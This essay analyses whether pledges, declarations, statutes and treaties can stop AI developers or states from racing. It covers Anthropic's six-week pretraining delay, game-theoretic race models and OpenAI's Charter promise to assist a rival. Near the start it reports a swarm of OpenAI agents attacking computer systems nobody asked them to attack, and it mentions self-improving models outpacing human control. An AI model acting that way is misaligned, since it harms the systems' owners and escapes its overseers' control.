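# Whether Commitments Between AI Developers or States Can Restrain Unilateral Escalation

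## The commitments and the moves they are meant to prevent

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called this and the company's other new steps voluntary and unilateral, and no rival had promised to wait in return.

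A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable AI models, and each has reason to worry about what the others will do if it slows down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay, gave two reasons for slowing down anyway. The first was that AI models had begun to help build their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that leading figures at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea of a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. The short messages it quotes did not specify a pace or a date.

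Whether a promise can keep one party from racing ahead alone depends, to begin with, on what that party might do.

### Three ways to escalate

Unilateral escalation happens when one developer or state, without the others' consent, speeds up AI development or trains or deploys a system that the others have agreed to hold back. The clearest case is a faster training programme, in which a developer buys more computing power or starts using each new model to develop the next one sooner than its rivals do.

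Another move is early release, in which a developer ships a finished model before doing the testing that others would have waited for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding a release back does not slow the growth of capabilities, because the developer can keep building in the meantime. But an early release does speed up the followers, who can train their own models on the released model's outputs (distillation) and copy methods that the leader has shown to work. ChinaTalk supposes, for the sake of argument, that such borrowing gives Chinese developers about six months of progress.

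A government could also run a secret project with no product to sell. Other parties might not see the training or the finished system, and a promise between companies would not bind the government.

A commitment that covers one of these moves can leave another unrestricted. Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, the usual measure of this stage, does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. So a developer could hold its pretraining at the current level and keep improving its models by other means.

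None of this requires bad intentions. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rivals' has an extra reason to go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates the size of that incentive as the damage from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the chance of a safe outcome if the developer leads and the chance if its rival does. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the website LessWrong, used illustrative figures to describe Anthropic's position. If a developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well in its hands and 60% in anyone else's, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. Every developer can reason this way at once, but they cannot all be safer than their rivals.

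### What the parties promise

A pledge to refrain is a promise not to train, deploy or speed up under stated conditions. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic, alongside its delay, pledged that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

A pledge to assist commits a party to help another under stated conditions, either by joining its project or by backing it against a party that breaks the rules. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Such a promise would take a competitor out of the race when racing is most dangerous. A promise to back a party against a rule-breaker is closer to a treaty alliance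 between states.

A pledge to inform commits a developer or state to tell others about its capabilities, incidents or plans. The incident hotline between the United States and China, whose establishment Amodei applauds in his November essay, would depend on such a pledge. Telling a rival about an accident does not directly restrain anyone, but it matters because restraint is hard to sustain without knowing what rivals are doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival developers followed comparable standards.

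### Who the parties are and how close they run

The parties are frontier developers and the governments that can regulate them or use them to race other states. Frontier developers are the companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The four largest American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. China's developers include large technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek.

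Amodei defended the length of his six-week delay by pointing to how close the race is. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Other estimates of the lead over China fall near the bottom of that range. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind on dozens of tests, and ChinaTalk says six to seven months. By those estimates, six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, and it would be nearly half of a company's lead over an American rival three months behind.

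The American lead depends partly on how closely Chinese developers can follow American work, so a US slowdown would also give them less to follow. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely, and argues on this ground that the United States could slow down by law without an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier", Part 2*, thinks an agreement is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. The two could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about how much time safety research needs. Promises among American companies might provide much of that time if the research needs months, but China has to be a party if it needs years.

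### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers each choose between restraint and racing. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to its rival.

An assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Race** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

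A prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing while the other side holds back, which is 2 in the assurance game and 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) fixes the other payoffs at the same values and puts the boundary between the two games at 3.

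In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does. It yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. In the assurance game, a developer does best by matching its rival. Mutual restraint is stable because a developer that abandons it drops from 3 to 2, but a mutual race is also stable because a developer that stops alone drops from 1 to 0. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes trust as what is needed to reach the better of these two outcomes.

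How much a developer must trust its rival before restraint is the better choice depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival showing restraint. In the assurance game, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If the reward for racing alone rises from 2 to 2.5, the developer needs to be two-thirds sure. At 2.9 it needs to be about 91% sure, and at 3 no degree of confidence is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*.

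A promise raises *p* if the other party believes it. In the assurance game, that can be all the parties need, because each wants to keep its word once it expects the other to show restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party that believes its rival's promise still does better by racing, so the payoffs themselves have to change. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 1 on whoever races would be enough, provided it is actually imposed.

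Even in the assurance game, talk may not be enough to secure restraint. A developer that has already decided to race still gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it too has a motive to promise restraint. The promise must therefore be credible, meaning that others have reason to expect its maker to keep it even when doing so is to the maker's disadvantage.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives either game from a single model of two states, depending largely on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be. If both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, which game theorists call a deadlock, there is no bargain for a promise to protect. The race game in *Falling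 Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a deadlock in each single round and becomes a dilemma only when the players count the accumulated risk of disaster.

Companies' statements about themselves are weak evidence of which game they are in. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards suggests an assurance game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and would have good reason to make the same complaint. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made roughly this point in September when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. A company's decision to wait while its rivals continue is better evidence. No company with the payoffs in the second table would wait alone, so either Anthropic's payoffs were different, at least for a six-week delay, or the delay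 hurt it less than it appeared to.

### From a statement to a treaty

The weakest commitment is a one-sided statement, such as Anthropic's delay, which the company can revise at any time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

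In a joint declaration, several parties sign the same text, so each can at least hold the others to it. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 is slightly weaker. As Kaplan describes it, each developer would individually adopt "common limits" and commit not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

A contract gives the other side a claim a court can enforce. A developer could sign one with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Contracts between competitors are harder to arrange, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

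A statute can impose a common rule on every competitor at the same time, whether or not they consent, which removes much of the advantage of being the one who did not promise. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that, under the law Amodei outlines, regulators could block a company's internal training as well as its commercial releases. The rule would still apply only within the country's borders, or as far as the country can enforce it.

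Only a treaty binds states to one another. Amodei's model for such a treaty is the Cold War agreements that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks the most feasible agreement would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreed testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. This order is awkward because the speed limit would affect escalation most directly.

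A more legally binding commitment is not always more credible. A domestic court can fine a company that ignores a statute, while a state that breaks a treaty may face only whatever response other states are willing to make.

OpenAI's proposal shows how much a drafter can leave open at any of these levels. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the company did not say where the first limit should sit, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that did not. Anyone who has to draft a commitment, or judge whether one will hold, needs answers to those questions and several more:

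1. Does any party gain by breaking ranks, even if it believes that the others will keep their word?
2. What exactly does each party promise, what trigger (a stated event or measurement) brings the promise into force, and what exit clause lets a party suspend or change it?
3. What does a party lose by breaking the promise?
4. Can the others detect a breach while there is still time to act?
5. What will they do about it, and will they still want to do it when the moment comes?
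6. How much of what states have learned from treaty alliances carries over to AI?
7. What may competing companies lawfully agree among themselves, and what can legislation add?
8. Have companies kept promises of this kind when keeping them was costly?
9. Have states?
10. How much restraint does all this give anyone reason to expect?

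## Working out whether a party gains by breaking ranks

A party has no selfish reason to break a promise of restraint if speeding up would do it more harm than good, even when every rival keeps its word. Speeding up improves the party's chance of coming first but adds danger, which it shares with everyone else. Several models weigh these two effects, and their results range from a near-certain race to restraint that needs no enforcement. The results differ mostly because of a few assumptions, which someone drafting a commitment can check against the companies or states in question.

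### Caution as a handicap

This line of models begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

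Suppose nobody knows how capable any of the *n* teams is. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at total safety if μ is at least *en*. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), each team chooses half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), total safety is in each team's own interest, and a promise to be careful would need no enforcement.

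### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a November preprint, quantifies a similar trade-off in months and percentages. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides once what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A higher share ends the period sooner and leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe occurs, the labs compete for the prize of commercial leadership, and the earlier a lab reaches the end of the period, the more likely it is to win.

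Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. (A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.) A racing lab accepts another month only if the month lowers this total by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is only *r*. The symbols and Gan's baseline values are:

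- *N* is the number of labs, here 3.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, meaning how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25%.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start matters. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. At 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.
- π (pi, but not the number from geometry) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to own at the end. At 0.50, the prize is worth three times what a single lab keeps without it.

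An example shows where the formula comes from. One lab is level with two rivals and could arrive a month sooner. It would then get its money a month earlier, which is worth 0.25%, and its chance of the prize would rise from 33.3% to about 35%. If the value it keeps without the prize is 1, the prize is worth 3, and a one-in-three chance of winning it brings the lab's expected total to 2. The better odds add about 0.05, or 2.5% of that total, so a month's head start is worth 2.75% altogether.

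Speeding up also adds danger, but because only one lab has done so, the hazard rises by a third of what it would if all three had. A month's delay across the industry must therefore reduce the hazard by three times 2.75% before this lab prefers to wait. The formula gives the same figure: 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.50 = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%.

A common rule moves all three labs together, so the calculation includes the full hazard. One of the labs wins the prize whatever the date, so the industry gains only earlier money from speed. That gain sets the 0.25% hurdle, and the hurdle under racing is 33 times as high.

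Suppose the three labs promise one another to keep to the common rule's pace, and each believes the others. At that pace, one more month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25%. The labs then face a lopsided prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that secretly arrives a month sooner adds a third of that, about 0.08%, to the hazard and gains 2.75%.

The outcomes in Gan's baseline differ about as much as the hurdles do:

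| | Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A share of 0.06% is close to a halt. Progress continues only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that better models speed up research. The last row is closer to what governments have discussed, and there the industry achieves less than half of the available reduction in risk, which is consistent with Lifland's case for a long slowdown.

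A promise to spend more on safety does not change a lab's incentive to hurry. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs put all of the remaining 75% into capabilities and race harder, and the risk falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

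Complete openness would slow the labs down. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research, so the labs would choose the pace set by the common rule without being required to. Gan concedes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it reaches foreign rivals.

### One lab holding back alone

Gan also works out what happens when a single lab limits itself and its two rivals do whatever suits them best.

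| Restrained lab's share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same limit on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case, a lab that adopts the limit alone achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction the limit would bring if it applied to everyone. Its rivals even slow down a little, from 50%, because with one competitor nearly out of the race, each has close to an even chance of winning the prize, and another month's lead adds less to what it already expects.

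That response is fragile, however. Gan shows that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps without it, where *N* is the number of labs. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs, which is exactly the baseline value, and 8 for four labs. With more labs, one lab's restraint is therefore more likely to make the others speed up.

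The model also bears on Anthropic's six-week delay. A lab in Gan's race has already chosen the speed at which the reduced danger from a little more delay would be worth about as much to it as the prize money it would lose. A short delay would therefore leave it almost no worse off, while slowing to the common rule's pace would leave it much worse off. If Anthropic is in roughly that position, its willingness to delay alone for six weeks is little evidence of whether it would do so for two years.

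### The number of competitors

Each lab is harder to hold back when there are more of them. With the prize and κ unchanged, Gan gets a hurdle of 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each added lab reduces the share of the total danger that any one lab controls, and gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. In the model, two labs put 11% of their computing power into racing, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five labs put in 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. The United States alone has four large frontier developers.

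The result depends partly on how Gan counts danger. The baseline splits a fixed total hazard among the labs. If each additional lab adds its own hazard instead, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs, and each lab may race less hard when there are more of them. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

Armstrong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the outcome safer. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

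One proposal is to encourage teams to merge, which a pledge to assist could bring about. On Gan's figures, going from three labs to two would cut the risk by 22 percentage points, and going from four to three by only 6. But Gan keeps each lab's computing power the same as the number of labs changes. Two labs that merged would presumably pool their computing power and could go faster than either did before, which would offset some of the reduction in risk.

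### How far to trust Gan's numbers

These percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capabilities. The 8.3% hurdle follows from that choice, so it is not evidence that labs race this hard. The exercise does show that, in a world this dangerous, impatience and shared danger alone would produce a hurdle of 0.75%. That is far too low to explain such a fast race, so something like the prize must account for the rest.

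How much of the added risk from racing comes from the contest for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first eliminates 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard of its own research, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

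Gan varied the inputs:

- **The value of a head start.** Halving κ brings the racing risk down to 49%, and doubling it takes the labs to their maximum speed and 81%.
- **The size of the prize.** If the prize is a quarter of what the labs stand to own instead of half, the risk is also 49%.
- **The danger itself.** If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing lab's hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. The common rule then lowers the risk from 25% to about 4%.
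- **The length of the takeoff.** If it lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule stretches it to 84 months and again lowers the risk to 4%.

No value of κ reproduces the model's starting point, in which labs choose a 50% share, if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months or the danger at full speed is below about 12%. With a short takeoff and κ at its baseline value, labs race at the maximum. With a danger below 12%, they would exceed the 50% share even without a prize for speed. This second case matters because surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan replies that a model of a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure than a survey about AI in general.

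Labs race faster than the common rule in all the cases Gan reports. How much faster depends on inputs that nobody has measured.

### When rivals can respond

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and keep it, so none of them can react to a breach. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September working paper, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment, anywhere between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions around AI, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more capable firm passes the threshold, and the hazard never falls the further past it the firm goes. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's.

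If the firms start level at the threshold, they can keep pace with it together or they can both race. Racing makes each firm faster by 1 − *g*, which makes profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh compare this with the "effective hazard", a single constant rate of danger that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the real, changing one. They find three cases:

- **Effective hazard below (1 − *g*)(α − β).** Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they study keeps both firms at the threshold for good. This is the deadlock of the previous section.
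- **Effective hazard between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α.** Racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- **Effective hazard above (1 − *g*)α.** Pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not, because a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never will.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. One of the paper's examples has an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Mutual pacing is then worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.34 for a mutual race. But a leader that slows down while its rival races ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. A promise that is believed would be enough to move these two firms from the equilibrium where both race to the better one where both pace.

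This model does not produce a prisoner's dilemma at any level of danger. A firm that breaks ranks gains nothing lasting, because its rival sees the move at once and races as well. The only question is whether the firms prefer that both race or that neither does.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But if the leader is already far beyond the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean losing growth for a long time while the danger continues. So a promise between two firms that could have held early may fail later.

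### What rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of a breach late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. In their analysis, a firm that breaks ranks can race for the length of the lag before anyone reacts, and by then its rival cannot catch up.

When the effective hazard is in its lowest range, pacing fails whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can hold at any lag. In between, pacing holds only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff however far the firms race. The longest lag that works depends heavily on the hazard. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.6 of the model's units of time. With a constant hazard of 0.6, a third lower, it is about 0.09, nearly seven times shorter.

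An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that each advance at full speed until stopping for good. The danger comes only from development, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where further development would not benefit it even if its rival had stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

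If one party stops and its rival is slow to learn of it, the rival moves ahead and the danger continues until it notices. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's main numerical example, the delay would have to average 15 units of time, in a race where disaster would strike after 1 unit on average. Under those conditions, slow news alone would rarely prevent a stop.

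Doubts about the rival do more harm. Fudenberg and Koh add to their model a chance that the other firm is irrational and will never stop. With an average delay of 2 units and the same danger, every equilibrium is an endless race if each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Above that threshold, a joint stop can hold. Once the probability passes about 17%, further increases make an endless race between two rational firms less likely.

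Faster news of what the other side is doing makes it safer to stop first, but it also means a party loses less by racing on until the other side has visibly stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, a joint stop can hold when news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average, fails when it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3, and can hold again when it takes less than that. Modest improvements in monitoring could therefore make a joint stop fail between parties that barely trust each other.

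Two features of AI fit this second model badly. First, finished models can remain dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that in that case firms respond to how fast the danger grows rather than how high it is, and that a high but steady danger prolongs the race because the firms have less future to protect. Second, a pause of the kind companies have proposed can end at any time. The threat of resuming can support an early stop, but it can also keep a race going past the point where both firms would otherwise have given up.

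Armstrong and colleagues had already found that information can raise the danger. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows its own, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

This is consistent with the September paper, where openness helps, because the two involve different information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and have no agreement to enforce. In the September paper, firms learn whether a rival has departed from a shared pace, and they can respond. A drafter should therefore want the parties to know a great deal about whether each is complying, but should be more careful with information about who is ahead and by how much.

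Even good monitoring can become inadequate with time. Gan (2026) observes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a companion paper about countries, that computing power keeps growing during a pause. A party that cheats in the third year can therefore reach the frozen frontier faster than one that cheats in the first, leaving the others less time to respond. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one of Gan's examples, that condition holds until month 18.9.

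### Where the models part

Labs in Gan's model break a promise that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model might keep, mainly because the models differ in how quickly rivals can respond. Breaking ranks gives a developer an advantage with no downside if rivals cannot react until the race is over, but no head start if they react immediately. Real developers fall between these extremes, and an agreement can make their reactions faster or slower.

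The models also differ on how rivalry affects restraint. In Gan's model, the more a head start matters, the harder it is to hold anyone back. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that cooperation becomes easier when a rival's progress does more damage to a firm's profits. The size of Gan's prize does not depend on how fast the labs go, so a mutual race costs them nothing commercially. Fudenberg and Koh's firms erode each other's profits as they race, which gives both a reason to avoid racing. Gan's model fits better if the first company to build a superhuman AI researcher would keep its customers for good, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits better if a few companies would go on matching each other's products and cutting each other's margins.

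Whether a party gains by breaking ranks also depends on whose research creates the danger. In Gan's baseline, every lab contributes, so two-thirds of the hazard remains when one lab stops. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the leader creates the danger, so a leader that pauses makes everyone safer, at least until its rival overtakes it. With several American developers only a few months apart, Gan's assumption seems more realistic, but it offers less hope for voluntary restraint.

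All three economic models count only what the companies themselves would lose. Executives who also care about surviving a catastrophe, or about other people surviving it, have a stronger reason for restraint than the models allow. Some have spoken as if they do care. *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answering "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would join. Amodei said he would prefer that too. If they meant it, their companies are not in a deadlock, but they could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

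### What to estimate first

A drafter should begin with the head start a party could gain before the others respond, and how much that head start would be worth to it. The size of the danger matters as much in the models, but the figures Gan cites for it range from 5% to 75%, and negotiation is unlikely to settle them. The possible head start is easier to estimate. It depends on how much computing power a party has, how quickly the party can use it to build better AI models, and how long it could keep the work hidden. The agreement itself can also reduce the head start.

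In Gan's baseline, a lab that got three months ahead of two rivals holding to the common pace would raise the value of its stake by about 8%, after subtracting the small extra danger to itself. With κ half as large, the gain would be a little under 5%. An agreement has to take away more than this gain from any party that breaks it, or shorten the head start until the gain is too small to tempt them. If the parties' computing power is growing, the drafter will have to repeat the estimate for each year the agreement is meant to last.

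## Deciding what to promise, when it applies and how it ends

The wording of a promise affects how much a party can gain by breaking it, because the wording determines which head starts count as a breach. A drafter has to choose what the party promises, what triggers the promise and how the party can get out of it. AI companies have published several kinds of promises, the most generous of which was OpenAI's offer to help a competitor win.

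### Helping a rival to finish first

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter in April 2018, more than four years before it released ChatGPT. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

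The idea fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If the rival drops out, the leader can be more careful. But the leader has to know what dropping out involves, and the Charter does not specify whether OpenAI would only have to stop training more capable models or also give up customers. Stopping training would be enough to end a race in capabilities, while giving up customers as well would cost OpenAI its income and, with it, much of its ability to help anyone.

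The meaning of assistance is just as open to interpretation. OpenAI could satisfy the wording by lending a rival its safety researchers or by giving it computing power. Researchers who test the rival's models would make the project more careful. Extra computing power could make it faster, the same problem that arises when two labs merge in Gan's model. Lending researchers would serve the commitment's purpose better, since OpenAI's stated worry was a lack of time.

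OpenAI said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements", and none is public. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of campaigners that includes a former OpenAI employee, asked the company to disclose how it would put the promise into practice. Leaving the terms until later makes them harder to agree on. By the time the promise applies, the leading developer may think it can win without help, and OpenAI will have investors, staff and customers who would lose if it stopped competing.

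The Charter also doesn't name anyone to judge whether a rival is "value-aligned", a term it leaves undefined. OpenAI would decide for itself, and a company about to lose a race has a strong incentive to set that standard high. A drafter could give the decision to someone else or replace "value-aligned" with practices that an outsider can observe. For example, a rival might qualify if it allows embedded evaluators and has published the results of its safety tests for two years.

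### Whether OpenAI should already be helping

OpenAI's Charter says only that a typical trigger "might be" "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A forecast is an awkward trigger in any case, because two honest people can disagree about it until the event happens.

There is a good case that the condition has been met. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing for the GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked about AGI, he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Anyone who thinks AGI has arrived must put the chance of success within two years above one half. Anthropic is also close, since by Amodei's account it is rarely more than a few months from its American rivals. It has also delayed training to work on safety,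 as one would expect of a safety-conscious project. On this reading, OpenAI should at least have opened talks with Anthropic.

OpenAI's best reply is that its promise applies only if a rival gets close to AGI "before we do", and if Brockman is right, OpenAI got close first. The Charter also seems to be written for a single leader that OpenAI could help to reach AGI. With Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers still competing, OpenAI's departure would give Anthropic little extra time. In Gan's baseline, going from four labs to three lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 6 percentage points.

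The reply succeeds on the wording. But a company that always believes it is ahead will never have to help anyone, and one that knows it is behind can cite the other competitors as a reason not to help. The argument about other competitors is stronger because it concerns the promise's purpose. It suggests that a promise to assist needs several parties, each bound to support whichever project they have agreed should go first.

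OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft also once depended on AGI, which affected how much money changed hands. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, according to a history of the arrangement by the programmer Simon Willison. A later contract reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026, the two companies changed their deal so that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments run through 2030 whatever its technology achieves. Tech Trenches quotes Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". A profit figure or a date can be checked, but the Charter still relies on a definition of AGI that Brockman treats as a matter of personal opinion.

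### What remains of the Charter promise

The promise once had some legal support. Until 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm put the mission and the Charter's principles above any duty to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in a letter about the restructuring. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that sells shares but has a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

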